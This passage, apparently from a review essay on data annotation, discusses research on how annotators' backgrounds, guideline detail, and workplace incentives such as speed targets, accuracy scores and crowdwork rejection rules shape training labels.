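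Not all workers wanted to reflect. Some wrote only a word or two, and others found it painful to revisit their childhoods or awkward to admit advantages. Arzberger and colleagues interpret the short answers as deliberate withdrawal, though some of those workers may just have been in a hurry.

The study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether reflection changed anyone's ratings. The researchers chose texts full of cues about fairness and asked the workers about identity before asking for a judgment, so it is unsurprising that the workers mentioned identity. One woman criticised the beauty advertisement for excluding people on low incomes but tagged the passage "gender", even though the list included class, perhaps because the researchers had asked about gender but not money in the opening exercise.

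*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) reports an experiment with a comparison group. The researchers recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada through Prolific. Half had experience relevant to what they would label, such as immigrants labelling posts about immigration, and half did not. In each half, 30 people had a conversation about their lives before labelling and 22 did not.

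The conversation began with a short story on the same theme as the posts, such as a heated town meeting about housing for migrants. A chatbot then asked up to five questions about the participant's background, and a language model turned the answers into a first-person account of about 174 words. The participant could reread the account while labelling. People in the comparison group labelled the posts first and answered questions about their connection to the topic afterwards.

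Everyone rated ten posts on a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful". The researchers had written 30 posts on immigration, religion and gender, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." They designed the posts so that readers with different experiences would be likely to disagree about them, and the effects would therefore probably be smaller on ordinary posts.

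People who had the conversation gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 in the comparison group (p = .029, r = .25). An effect of this size means that a random person from the conversation group would give a higher average rating than a random person from the comparison group about five times in eight. The conversation group also rated the posts as more relevant to their own identity or experience, at 3.35 compared with 2.94 (p = .041, r = .24). The share of "clearly harmful" labels rose from 9.5% to 17.3%.

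The labels also spread out. Munir and colleagues measured the spread for each post with entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose point i on the scale. Entropy is 0 bits when everyone chooses the same point and about 2.32 bits when all five points are equally popular. It averaged 2.05 bits with the conversation and 1.88 without it (p = .011), and it was higher for 20 of the 30 posts. Agreement corrected for chance fell from .111 to .066, both close to zero.

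The results differed by topic. On the six posts only about religion, the average harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed about the same, so people had moved together towards a harsher judgment. On the six only about gender, the average barely changed but the spread grew, so people had moved in opposite directions. Agreement rose slightly on immigration, from .082 to .096, and that topic had more than half of the participants. The overall fall in agreement therefore came from the two smaller groups, which had only 12 people in each condition.

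### Did the questions create the difference?

Participants who have just spent several minutes telling a chatbot about their background can guess that the researchers expect it to matter, and may then give the answers they think the researchers want. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Munir and colleagues accept that it could explain the higher harm ratings, but offer the wider spread as their main evidence against this explanation.

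That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a demand effect that influences only some people can produce both results. Suppose ten people would all rate a post 2, but five of them guess that the researchers hope for a harsher judgment and rate it 4. The average rises from 2 to 3 and the entropy rises from 0 bits to 1. The comparison group had no conversation, so a group that had an equally long conversation about cooking would make a better test.

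The written explanations have a similar problem. In a sample of 24 participants, those who had the conversation based 51% of their explanations on their own experience, their group membership or their familiarity with a type of argument, compared with 21% in the comparison group. But two of the 12 from the conversation group ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence. Five of the 12 accounts the language model wrote for them included something their conversations didn't support, so some participants may have been following the model's version of their lives.

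Smart and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in earlier work by Maarten Sap and others. Annotators tended to rate posts as more toxic when the wording resembled Black American English, but this bias was weaker when the researchers told them about the resemblance. The annotators who were told may have understood the posts better or wanted to avoid looking racist.

Even a real change in how people read the posts wouldn't make the later labels the correct ones. The conversation and related steps took about ten extra minutes, and ordinary readers don't spend ten minutes thinking about their upbringing before they see a post. A platform that wants to predict those readers' reactions should probably prefer the comparison group's labels, while a panel hearing an appeal against a post's removal might want the more considered ones.

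### How much a demographic group predicts

Another objection is that knowing someone's group tells you little about how they will label a particular item. In the experiment by Munir and colleagues, people with relevant experience rated harm at about 3.04 on average and people without it at about 2.91, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .61). The Chicago study found a large difference between groups, but its two local annotators still disagreed with each other about aggression on 13.4% of the tweets. Munir and colleagues also cite work by Matthias Orlikowski and others, who predicted people's labels much better from their earlier labels than from their demographics.

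This is a strong reason not to treat a demographic form as a substitute for asking people. A company that hires one immigrant to label posts about immigration has not learned what immigrants think. It also cannot assume that a person's labels are consistent because of their social position, since some people are stricter than others.

But group membership can predict individual labels weakly and still affect which label the majority chooses. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another, equally large, find a comment offensive. Knowing a person's group lets you guess their label correctly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and group membership accounts for only 4% of the variance in the labels. Yet the majority label is "offensive" in one group and "acceptable" in the other. The team would reliably see this difference with enough annotators from each group, but almost certainly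 not with three annotators per item.

### The annotator or the organisation

Miceli and colleagues argue that researchers pay too much attention to annotators' subjectivity, and this criticism applies to this view as well. If a client's menu has seven ethnicities and no "cannot tell" option, hiring a more varied group of annotators will not change the available choices. A company can also announce that it has recruited diverse annotators while its managers still send back every label the client dislikes.

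Researchers who emphasise social position concede much of this. Smart and colleagues hold that annotators' culture and what they can recognise both affect the labels, but that annotators adjust their labels to what they think the client wants. They criticise research on annotation for celebrating cultural differences without seriously challenging inequality. *The Consensus Trap*, co-written by Miceli's collaborator Julian Posada, describes "performative alignment", in which workers suppress their own views because they fear losing pay.

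That concession is a problem for the view that labels express the annotator's social position. If workers hide what they think, their labels express the client's position, or the workers' guess at it, and a dataset can show high agreement among people who privately disagree. Keeping every individual label would not recover the hidden views, because nobody recorded them.

The two bodies of evidence also come from different kinds of workplace. The Chicago researchers told their local annotators to use their own judgment, and the Prolific studies asked people how their lives affected their reading. Miceli and colleagues watched companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia where the client had the final say. As might be expected, background mattered more in the Chicago and Prolific studies and hierarchy mattered more at the companies, but neither result shows which matters more across the industry.

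An experiment could test the effects of social position and pay penalties together. Annotators from two communities would label the same posts, and a random half of each community would lose pay whenever their label differed from the client's. If the communities' labels differed only without the penalty, the penalty would be hiding a real difference in how they read the posts. If the two communities gave much the same labels in both conditions, social position would not matter much for those posts, and recruiting a more diverse group to label them would change little.

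## Whether more detailed instructions can remove the need for judgment

Recruiting different annotators changes little if the guidelines settle how to label each item. The measurement view and the situated view differ on whether guidelines can do that.

On the measurement view, after enough rounds of added rulings and examples, only a few items will still need a decision. Garfinkel's argument about rules implies that new cases will keep turning up that the guidelines don't settle. Both views are compatible with the claim that better guidelines help.

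### Two hundred disputed tweets

The best evidence for guidelines comes from an experiment on hate speech. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) had 60 Mechanical Turk workers in Britain label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful. The researchers chose difficult tweets, on which three annotators in an earlier project had split two to one. They randomly assigned the workers to three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions. The table reports agreement as a percentage and as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators.

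| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the tweet was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition had no measurable effect. Under it, a tweet was hate speech if it was abusive and targeted a protected group, such as women, or someone for belonging to one. Annotators who read this agreed with each other no more than those who gave their personal opinion, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. Those who read the definition probably relied on their own sense of "abusive", much as the others relied on their own sense of "hateful".

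The full guidelines made a large difference, even though the annotators were crowdworkers with no supervisor nearby. So a written text can convey much of what annotators in a labelling company learn from reviewers and colleagues. Some of the gain may have come from a sentence telling this group, but not the short-definition group, to disregard personal feelings. That sentence seems unlikely to explain most of the difference, but a fourth group given the short definition and that sentence would have shown how much it contributed. The pay was also unusually good, at £16 an hour or more, and guidelines help only if annotators have time to read them.

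Even a long list of rules can leave annotators with a lot to decide. Röttger and colleagues reviewed how researchers had made 11 datasets of abusive language. One team had given its annotators 11 criteria for hate speech, including whether a post "uses a *problematic* hashtag", so the annotators had to decide which hashtags were problematic. The two datasets that followed written rules most closely had very detailed guidelines, but both teams still needed experts to help settle disagreements.

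An average agreement of 93.7% is also compatible with very different kinds of disagreement. With 20 annotators, it could mean that on each of about 126 of the 200 tweets, one annotator disagreed with the other 19, and that everyone agreed on the rest. Those disagreements would look like slips, which a majority vote removes. But the same average could come from ten-to-ten splits on about 24 tweets and unanimous labels on the other 176. That would suggest that the guidelines did not settle how to label about one tweet in eight, and a majority vote on those tweets would be little better than chance. Röttger and colleagues published their annotated data, so someone could check which pattern is closer to the truth.

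Röttger and colleagues recommend detailed guidelines only for what they call *prescriptive* annotation, in which everyone applies one belief, such as a platform's content policy. In what they call *descriptive* annotation, the client wants to find out what people believe. They consider gaps inevitable even in guidelines for prescriptive work. Facebook's content guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. Because annotators must fill the gaps from their own experience, the researchers advise teams to recruit people of varied backgrounds even when the guidelines are strict.

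### New difficulties after weeks of work

Unforeseen cases are unlikely to appear in two hundred tweets from one collection. *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock et al., 2024) describes a longer project, in which a small team of annotators in the United States labelled 11,973 comments from news websites for six qualities, including compassion, curiosity and moral outrage. The annotators worked 17 hours a week for ten weeks. They first attended three training sessions, where they labelled examples, discussed their disagreements and helped improve the definitions. The researchers then stopped changing the definitions but kept meeting the annotators every week to discuss hard cases.

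Weeks into the work, the annotators were still finding new problems in how to interpret the definitions. For example, "compassion" could mean seeing things from another person's perspective or having empathy, and "empathy" could mean knowing what someone thinks or feeling what they feel. A comment that accurately explains why a neighbour is angry but shows no sympathy would be compassionate on one reading and not on another. One annotator recalled that the annotators had to devise "more specific attribute definitions" as the project went on, although the official definitions no longer changed.

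New material brought new problems, such as the jargon of an online community or the politics of another country. One annotator struggled with comments about Canadian politics and Catholic teaching. In later batches, the researchers filtered out comments containing terms such as "Trudeau" to limit Canadian politics. A team can always reduce the need for judgment by leaving out the items that require it, but a model then can't learn from the team's labels how to handle such items.

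The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected score on which 1 means perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.44 to 0.63 across the six qualities. Earlier crowdworkers, who had labelled similar data from a template and had no discussions, scored between 0.19 and 0.31 on five of these qualities. In two pilot studies with crowdworkers, the range rose from 0.09–0.25 to 0.12–0.43 after the researchers refined the definitions. Better definitions seem to have helped, and training and discussion seem to have helped further. But these comparisons are loose because the people and the comments also differed. Annotators who discuss hard cases every week also no longer make fully independent judgments.

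A defender of guidelines could reply that this project did not test written rules fairly. Each quality had a definition of about one sentence, which is closer to the short definition in the hate-speech experiment than to the full guidelines. The researchers had fixed these definitions, so what the annotators worked out in later weeks was not added to the official text. The difficulties might have gradually disappeared if someone had kept adding the answers.

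### Describing everything in a video

In *Pixels and Weights*, the sociologist Isak Engdahl (2025) studied a project that did have extensive guidelines. The project created a benchmark, a dataset on which researchers compare models, from first-person videos of daily life. Nearly a thousand people in several countries recorded their activities, mostly with head-mounted cameras. Engdahl followed the project online for 14 months, watched recordings of its workshops, read its guidelines, and interviewed 15 computer scientists and machine learning practitioners.

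The scientists took their list of daily activities from an American government survey, but the list didn't settle what to film. When a volunteer mentioned an unlisted activity, such as rock climbing, a dataset expert whom Engdahl calls Jane would ask for a recording anyway. She treated the list as examples of what the team wanted, which is an instance of Garfinkel's "et cetera".

Two companies in the Global South then annotated the footage, a process that involved about four million sentences. Some of the annotators' instructions were exact. If a person sliced an apple, for instance, the label had to start when the person picked up the knife and the apple. But annotators also had to imagine telling a colleague who couldn't see the video "everything that happens in it", which nobody can do literally. In a six-second sample that Engdahl reproduces, the annotation mentions that a man used his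 left hand to grasp a water bottle and some drilling equipment, but not which hand he used to put down the paint roller or reach for the cup. Another annotator could have followed the same instruction and chosen different details.

The scientists had two people annotate each five-minute stretch, to get richer descriptions and catch mistakes. They also used software to extract categories from the descriptions, and those categories guided further annotation. In this part of the project, the annotators' judgment helped produce the rules.

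Engdahl interviewed scientists rather than annotators, so the study is better evidence of what the guidelines left open than of how annotators filled the gaps. It also doesn't show that the gaps did harm. If a model only needs to recognise someone slicing an apple, it hardly matters whether an annotator noted the left hand. That detail could matter for a model that learns how people handle objects. The scientists made separate layers of annotation for different tasks.

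### When annotators are experts

Hiring experts such as doctors or lawyers does not necessarily settle what the guidelines leave open. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021) studied labelling teams with domain experts and found three main patterns in how they designed their labels: principled, iterative and improvisational. Guidelines completed before labelling fit only the principled pattern well, because iterative teams revise their scheme in rounds and improvising teams make decisions as the work requires them. *Position* (2026), which draws on this study, argues that experts and developers must communicate to reach a shared understanding of what they are labelling and why.

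Guidelines can need many rounds of revision even when the material is fairly factual. For *Auto-AdvER* (2024), researchers labelled what car advertisements said about a vehicle's condition, its history and commercial offers. Two people at a university drafted the guidelines, and three data scientists from industry checked whether each category covered enough and whether any were missing. The guidelines went through ten iterations. The categories may have been hard to separate, since a phrase like "one careful owner" describes a car's history but also hints at its condition. The researcher who had led the drafting then labelled every advertisement. This was efficient but a weak test of the guidelines, because their author could fill any gaps from memory.

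Experts also disagree with one another. In *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), a biomedical expert and a computer science expert labelled the same 200 scientific abstracts, with a kappa of 0.788. The researchers trusted the biomedical expert's judgment and used her labels as the gold standard, so their choice of expert determined which label counted as correct when the two differed.

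For *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, Högberg interviewed 15 researchers who develop medical AI in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. One had neurologists paint brain regions onto images of brain slices, which could take a whole day per brain. Another, working on breast cancer, tried to find out which hospitals diagnosed most reliably and preferred data from university hospitals. A third said that thousands of diagnosis codes exist but that doctors use perhaps a hundred. If that is right, adding finer categories to a scheme won't necessarily produce finer labels.

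The breast cancer project also had a check that didn't depend on better instructions. Its researchers gave more weight to whether a woman had cancer five years later than to what a radiologist had seen at the screening. An early image may not contain enough information for anyone to be sure.

Law is a demanding test of whether careful wording removes judgment, since lawyers already work with carefully worded rules. In *Annotators-in-the-loop*, Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues found that annotating Italian court cases can be extremely difficult even for experts. They proposed a procedure that accounts for each annotator's certainty and has annotators negotiate. In *How to code a court decision?*, Eloi-Hammer examined how legal experts at a French "predictive justice" company annotated rulings and how the process changed over time.

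Camille Girard-Chanudet has done the most sustained fieldwork on law, observing AI projects at France's supreme court and Ministry of Justice between 2020 and 2024. Programmers once had to write legal concepts into software as explicit rules, and *Ground-truth is law* (2025) argues that machine learning has not removed the need for this conceptual work. For *The algorithmic Arc of Work*, she added interviews and documents from 2025 about an environmental health tool at another French ministry. She argues that the conceptual work has moved into data preparation, where experts, engineers and annotators each do part of it and few people notice. *Qui prend soin des algorithmes ?* (2026) reports that most of the annotators at the supreme court were women, and that their work helped determine how the algorithms operated.

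The rules for anonymising French rulings leave some decisions to judges. According to AHJUCAF's *Numérisation et anonymisation des arrêts* (2025), a presentation from an association of French-speaking high courts, the courts always hide the names of the parties and of third parties. The judge may also hide anything else that could threaten someone's privacy or safety, and addresses and identification numbers are usually hidden too. If a ruling mentions the only pharmacist in a named village, the rule about names doesn't cover the word "pharmacist", but neighbours will know who it is. Whether a detail identifies someone depends on what readers already know, so a judge has to decide. Annotators who prepare training data for anonymisation software have to either copy such decisions or make their own.

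### How much judgment is left, and whether it matters

Röttger and colleagues concede the regress argument's conclusion that some judgment always remains, but whether enough remains to matter depends on the task.

Detailed instructions leave little need for judgment in labeling ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles, such as those in CIFAR10H, where a rule on camper shells would settle most of the ambiguous pickups. They leave more for hate speech, though how much depends on whether the disagreements are scattered mistakes or evenly divided votes. Compassion and legal interpretation still seem to require a good deal of judgment, although nobody in these studies tried writing 300 pages of instructions on compassion. In medical images, some of the uncertainty comes from the image itself.

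Even if guidelines leave only a few cases unsettled, the consequences can be serious when those cases are the ones that matter most. Suppose the guidelines settle 99% of the passages in a set of rulings, and the other 1% are descriptions like the one of the pharmacist. If each ruling has 50 passages and the difficult ones occur at random, about 40% of the rulings will contain at least one. Software that handles every other passage correctly could score 99% and still expose people in a large share of the rulings. By contrast, annotators could disagree about which hand to mention in half of all videos without affecting a model that only has to recognise the activity.

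A team could test whether the unsettled cases run out by counting them over several rounds. Annotators would label 1,000 items separately and flag every item that the guidelines didn't settle. The team would add rulings for those items and repeat the exercise with a fresh batch. If the number of flags fell from 80 to 30, then 8, then 1, the result would match the measurement view's prediction for that task. If it stayed near 30, or jumped whenever the items came from a new website, the result would match the situated view's prediction. Annotators wouldn't flag items on which they feel certain but disagree with each other, so the team should also count those, and show them to the same people again a few weeks later to rule out slips.

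The team should then give the final guidelines to newcomers who took no part in the discussions. If the newcomers' labels match the experienced annotators' labels on fresh items, the text probably contains most of what the experienced group learned. If they don't match, the experienced annotators may be relying on unwritten habits. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses a similar design. Experts helped improve guidelines by reviewing revisions, answering questions, or labelling examples and giving reasons. The researchers then measured how well language models labelled separate test items with the resulting guidelines. A model given only the guidelines has no other source of information about the experts' decisions, although its training has already given it a great deal of information about how people use words.

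The team would need another experiment to measure whether the leftover items matter. They could label those items in each way the guidelines allow, train a model on each version, and compare the models on new cases, giving more weight to harmful mistakes. If the models behave alike, the annotators can decide the leftover items however they like. If the models differ, the client should choose between the readings and publish the choice so that people affected by the labels can object.

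## How pay, speed targets and error scores change labels

Annotators need time to work out the cases that guidelines leave open, and that time is usually measured. Labelling companies often set a number of items per hour and record each person's mistakes. Crowdwork platforms pay by the item, and only when the client accepts the answer. While deciding how to label an unclear item, an annotator may therefore also be thinking about their breaks, performance review or income.

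### Targets at two centres in India

Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Making Data Work Count*, studied two annotation centres in smaller Indian cities and towns. Chandhiramowuli made four visits of a week each between June and August 2022 and observed the work for 160 hours, sitting next to annotators and joining them in meetings, at lunch and on the bus. She also held nine long interviews with managers and senior team leaders. Managers helped choose the projects she followed, so the worst-run ones may be missing.

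Almost every project had an hourly tracker, usually a spreadsheet, where annotators entered how many items they had finished. One team leader reminded annotators that they could go to lunch only if they had done 25 in the hour. The counts also had sensible uses, since a low one could mean that the software was slow or that an annotator had a question. Das, a junior team leader on a project with a target of 250 products a day, worried about people who had finished only 30 or 40 in the morning. He expected them to make more mistakes in the afternoon, when they would have to rush to meet the target.

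Hourly targets didn't suit a project whose work arrived unpredictably. Nearly 100 annotators at one centre supported shops without cashiers, mostly in richer countries. In these shops, cameras and weight sensors track what customers pick up, and software works out the bill. When the software fails, an annotator in India watches the video and corrects the result. Managers couldn't control how many customers came in, so they measured average handling time, the mean number of minutes an annotator spends on a task. A daily report showed this figure for each person and each type of task, in green if it met a baseline agreed with the client and in red if it didn't.

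The centres also logged errors, counting a label as the annotator's mistake whenever a reviewer changed it. An annotator's accuracy was therefore the share of their labels that reviewers left unchanged. This figure fell when a reviewer wrongly changed a correct label, but not when the reviewer shared the annotator's misreading.

Managers combined all these figures into a performance score from 1 to 4. Besides productivity and accuracy, the score included "goodwill", which covered whether annotators were compliant, volunteered for tasks and supported their teammates, and whether they often asked for time off. Scoring compliance gives annotators a reason not to argue about a category they think is wrong, although Chandhiramowuli and colleagues don't report anyone losing marks for arguing.

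### How fast is fast enough?

Managers negotiated the speed targets with clients. When a new type of task arrived, some annotators worked on a sample, and the team calculated how many items they finished in an hour on average. A manager then proposed this number to the client, who had to agree before the real work could begin. On a mapping project, the team found that 50 tasks an hour was realistic, but the client expected 60 to 70 and pointed to samples its own people had tried. Going from 50 to 70 tasks an hour would cut an annotator's time for each task from 72 seconds to about 51.

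Each side had an interest in its own number, so neither is a neutral measurement. But even the team's figure was probably too high. Kantha, a senior manager, said that annotators could reach a certain count in one hour but couldn't keep it up when they repeated the same task for a long time. The sample hour leaves out this fatigue. Managers also couldn't easily resist, because they were seeking more work from the same clients.

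Commercial pressure sometimes led to more checking. The client for the cashierless shops hadn't paid for quality reviewers, but the centre reviewed every task at its own expense and reported that 99.5% were correct. It hoped this would persuade the client to pay for reviewers in future.

Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, found similar targets elsewhere in India. They interviewed 25 annotators, most of whom labelled images for self-driving cars. They also interviewed 10 industry experts who managed annotation in several countries and 12 practitioners who used the results. They did the interviews by video during the pandemic, so they couldn't watch anyone work. Wang also co-wrote the study of the two centres, so the papers are not fully independent.

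At these companies, the target was often the average speed of a test group, and managers commonly raised it as soon as most annotators could reach it. One annotator's target went from 30 images a day to 40, then 50, then 65. In an eight-hour day, that cuts the time for each image from 16 minutes to a little over 7. Some of the difference could come from practice. Another annotator became much faster after spending two weeks working out the software's keyboard shortcuts. But practice can't explain why one company set the same target for drawing boxes around objects and for semantic segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a category such as "tree" or "road".

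When a reviewer sent an image back, the annotator had to correct it the next day, and the correction didn't count towards that day's target. Annotators worked 8 to 10 hours a day and sometimes 12, and all said they weren't paid for the extra hours. A tight target can therefore lead to longer days instead of worse labels, and someone looking only at the dataset wouldn't notice.

Speed affected labels more directly when companies skipped project training to finish early. People who joined halfway through learned by sitting next to experienced colleagues and watching them, so they could pick up their mistakes as well as their useful habits.

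To catch such mistakes, the companies had a reviewer look at every label, a senior reviewer look at a sample, and a project manager do a final check. About 98% of labels were supposedly correct by the time they reached the client, and some companies demanded no errors at all. But the annotator whose target rose to 65 images said that reviewers had to check 250 a day. That leaves less than two minutes per image, which may be enough to spot a missing box but is not long to reconsider a difficult judgment.

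One annotator said a client rejected his team's labels for roadside grass because the team hadn't separated dry grass from gravel. The guidelines hadn't mentioned this distinction, and it was often hard to see in the photographs. When he pointed out that it sometimes made no difference, because a fence would keep the car away from both, he was told he was just being lazy.

He may well have been right about the fence, but he would have had less work if the client had agreed. Because the company measured him by how much he finished, nobody could easily tell a good objection from an attempt to make his target easier to meet. The client could have settled the question by asking its engineers whether the car's software used the distinction.

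### A family in a shop without cashiers

Annotators at the centres Chandhiramowuli visited often turned their screens towards a neighbour to ask for a second opinion. They asked whether a bottle was Coke or Dr Pepper, whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back, and whether two products were the same if their sellers named the colour differently.

In the most elaborate case, an adult entered one of the cashierless shops with three children, who raced each other through the aisles and grabbed whatever caught their eye. The adult put several of the things back. The software produced a bill when they left, and three or four annotators in India checked it together. Each followed one child through the video and worked out which products that child had successfully added to the basket. They then combined their findings to decide whether the bill was right.

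This task had a definite answer, because the family left with some products and not others. Dividing up the video was probably the best way to find it. But the centre's records linked every answer to a single annotator, so the data didn't show that annotators had collaborated. This would hardly matter for the family's bill, but it would matter if annotators settled questions of opinion the same way.

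Chandhiramowuli and colleagues argue that the centres' figures could not capture collaboration. The speed and accuracy figures could not, but the goodwill score covered whether annotators supported their teammates, so helping could earn them some credit. Helping could also put them behind target. On a project with a target of 25 items an hour, someone who spends ten minutes at a colleague's screen falls about four items behind.

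### Skipping an unclear product

Another team matched products from different online shops so that a client could compare prices. Teju, an annotator, had to decide whether two listings were for the same product, but she couldn't tell whether one of them was a film or a video game. The description sounded like a game, but it could have been for a film about a game, or a game based on a popular film. Her colleagues read the listings too, and none of them was sure. "Just skip this task," said Ram, another annotator. He warned that if their accuracy dropped, they would have to sit through a meeting and a lecture.

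Suppose a team has 1,000 tasks. The annotators get 99% of the 900 clear tasks right and 60% of the 100 ambiguous ones. If they answer everything, they get 891 + 60 = 951 right, an accuracy of 95.1%. If they skip 80 of the ambiguous tasks, they get 891 + 12 = 903 right out of 920, and their accuracy rises to 98.2% even though they are no better at the work. The dataset also loses most of its ambiguous cases, including about 48 that the annotators would have got right.

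If engineers test a model on the remaining items, its score rises too. A model that is right on 97% of the clear items and 60% of the ambiguous ones would score 93.3% on the full set and 96.2% on the reduced one. The engineers might then overestimate how well it will do in real shops, where some listings could still be a film or a game.

Annotators can also have a reason to skip items they would probably get right. If skipping has no penalty, an annotator with 95% accuracy can expect to lower that score by answering an item they have only a 90% chance of getting right. An hourly target may discourage skipping if skipped items don't count towards it, but annotators then have to balance the target against their accuracy.

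But skipping is sometimes the right decision. If the annotators in the example had answered the 80 tasks, about 32 of their answers would have been wrong, and a client might prefer no answer to one that unreliable. Teju's colleagues had already tried hard and still didn't know. If skipped items go to someone with more information, such as a person who can contact the seller, a skip button works much like the "cannot be labelled" option that Harvey and colleagues recommend. If the items are dropped, the client gets a dataset that is easier than the real task.

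The study doesn't report how many products annotators skipped or what happened to those products, so Ram's advice may have been unusual. A client could find out how much skipping matters by asking for the number of skipped items along with the accuracy figure, since 98.2% accuracy is much less impressive if the team skipped 8% of the work.

### Rejected work on crowdwork platforms

Crowdworkers have more to lose from a disputed answer because they may not be paid for it. Irani and Silberman's 2013 paper *Turkopticon* draws on four years of building and running a browser add-on of the same name, which let Mechanical Turk workers review the clients who posted tasks. The platform's rules allowed clients to reject an answer, pay nothing and still use it.

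The researchers asked workers what they would want in a "Workers' Bill of Rights", and 35 of the 67 who replied felt that clients regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily. The researchers meant the question to invite complaints, so the replies can't be used to estimate how often unfair rejection happened, but they suggest that many workers had to think about the problem.

A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rating, the share of their submitted tasks that clients had accepted. Many better-paid tasks were open only to people with a rating of at least 90%. Suppose a new worker has submitted 100 tasks and clients have accepted 95. If another client then rejects a batch of 20, the rating falls to 79%, and the worker needs 130 acceptances in a row to get back to 90%. The same 20 rejections would lower the rating of someone who had already submitted 5,000 tasks from 95% to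 94.6%. Newcomers, who know least about what clients want, therefore have the strongest reason to avoid risking rejection.

In *Being A Turker*, Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues (2014) studied how workers dealt with these risks. Their study was ethnomethodological, like Garfinkel's, but it drew on Turker Nation, an online forum used mainly by American workers. Over seven months, Martin spent more than 200 hours reading their posts to one another. Since the workers weren't answering a researcher's questions, they had less reason to say what one might want to hear. But people who join a forum may be more committed than other workers, and the researchers make claims only about this forum's members.

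The largest part of the forum was about which clients to trust. Members described how much a task paid per hour, how quickly the client approved it, and whether the client answered questions. They also spent a lot of unpaid time searching for tasks and learning how to do them. *Turk-Life in India* (Gupta, Martin and colleagues, 2014) likewise describes the work Indian crowdworkers did to maintain their reputations.

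Forum members were especially wary of "majority rules" tasks, for which a client paid only if a worker's answer matched the one most workers gave. The researchers report that workers considered these tasks particularly risky when they called for subjective judgment. One member asked about a client who offered two cents for ten multiple-choice questions on these terms. She thought it might be all right because the questions were about facts, not opinions. Another advised against it, partly because of the majority rule.

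Suppose a worker finds a comment offensive, and each of three other workers has a 70% chance of calling it acceptable. If the client pays only for answers that match the majority of those three, the worker will be paid 78% of the time for "acceptable" and 22% of the time for "offensive". At ten cents an answer, the worker can expect to earn about eight cents for "acceptable" and two cents for the honest label. If everyone who finds the comment offensive makes the same calculation and answers "acceptable", the dataset will show complete agreement on a comment that 30% of the workers objected to.

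The forum posts are better evidence that workers avoided these tasks than that they changed their answers. Avoidance can affect labels too, because the people who remain may be less experienced, more desperate for money or more confident that others agree with them. *The Consensus Trap* describes an "incentive paradox", in which quick, generic answers pay best even though the client needs the detail they leave out. That fits the calculation, but the review didn't measure how often workers answer this way.

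Fear of rejection can also make people careful. One forum member, who did some tasks while looking after two children, accepted that a client was right to reject her work because she hadn't concentrated enough. Another liked a client who paid badly but had never rejected his work, and he did that client's tasks on the sofa with the television on. Workers might give more honest opinions to a client who never rejects anything, but they might also be less careful.

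Workers had little chance of getting a bad rejection reversed. Dahn Tamir, who ordered large amounts of work, told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the task itself. At a crowdsourcing company run by Rick, the team would consider changing a method of checking answers if it drew many complaints, but it rarely reversed decisions already made. A good complaint might therefore improve later labels without getting the worker paid.

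Much of this fieldwork is more than ten years old, but Silva's 2026 study found the same payment rule. Irani's later history of the Turkopticon project, also called *Turkopticon*, covers the years up to 2024, when the project turned from software to organising workers. Sherry Stanley was the first Mechanical Turk worker to become its lead organiser.

### Experiments with pay

None of these fieldworkers compared labels given under pressure with labels given to the same items without it. Experiments that vary pay at random come closer to measuring the effect.

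Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, had 1,000 workers on Mechanical Turk look for spelling mistakes in an article. This is proofreading, not labelling, but the researchers had put in 20 mistakes, so they knew the right answers. Everyone could earn 50 cents. Some workers could earn another dollar if they found at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. This group found 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus, and so did workers who received the extra dollar regardless of how they did.

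The experiment also tested the effect of fearing rejection. The researchers promised some workers that they would be paid if they found just one mistake. Among workers who weren't offered a bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Ho and colleagues suggest that people on the platform normally work harder because they worry that a client will reject poor work. The promise may instead have led workers to think the client didn't need a thorough job.

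Ho and colleagues then compared four tasks and found that bonuses helped only on those where people who spent longer also did better. They call such tasks "effort-responsive". Proofreading is an example, since a second reading usually turns up more mistakes. Teju's product was different, because several people had already read the listings and the information they needed wasn't there. A bonus might persuade an annotator to look more carefully, but it can't supply missing information.

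This may explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Ho and colleagues cite one by Mason and Watts in which higher pay led workers to complete more tasks but not to do them better. They suggest that workers do well even for low pay when a task is easy or the instructions make clear what the client expects. In an experiment by Shaw and others, most incentives made little difference, but the bonuses were only three cents on top of 30.

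Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested a bonus on a real labelling task. They asked 307 people to decide whether the building entrance in each of 100 photographs was "barrier-free" for someone in a wheelchair. About a third had detailed rules, another third had an incomplete version, and the rest knew only that a wheelchair user had to be able to get in without help. Everyone received £4.50, and some could earn another £3 if they were right on at least eight of ten photographs picked at random.

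People with the chance of a bonus were right 80.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% for the others, and took 27% longer over each photograph. In separate analyses of the three sets of instructions, the bonus made a statistically significant difference only for people with the detailed rules, who reached 86.7%.

The effect may have been small partly because the bonus was easy to win. Someone who was right 78.2% of the time, and equally likely to be right on any photograph, would have had about a 62% chance of getting it. Raising their accuracy to 80.1% would have increased that chance to only about 68%.

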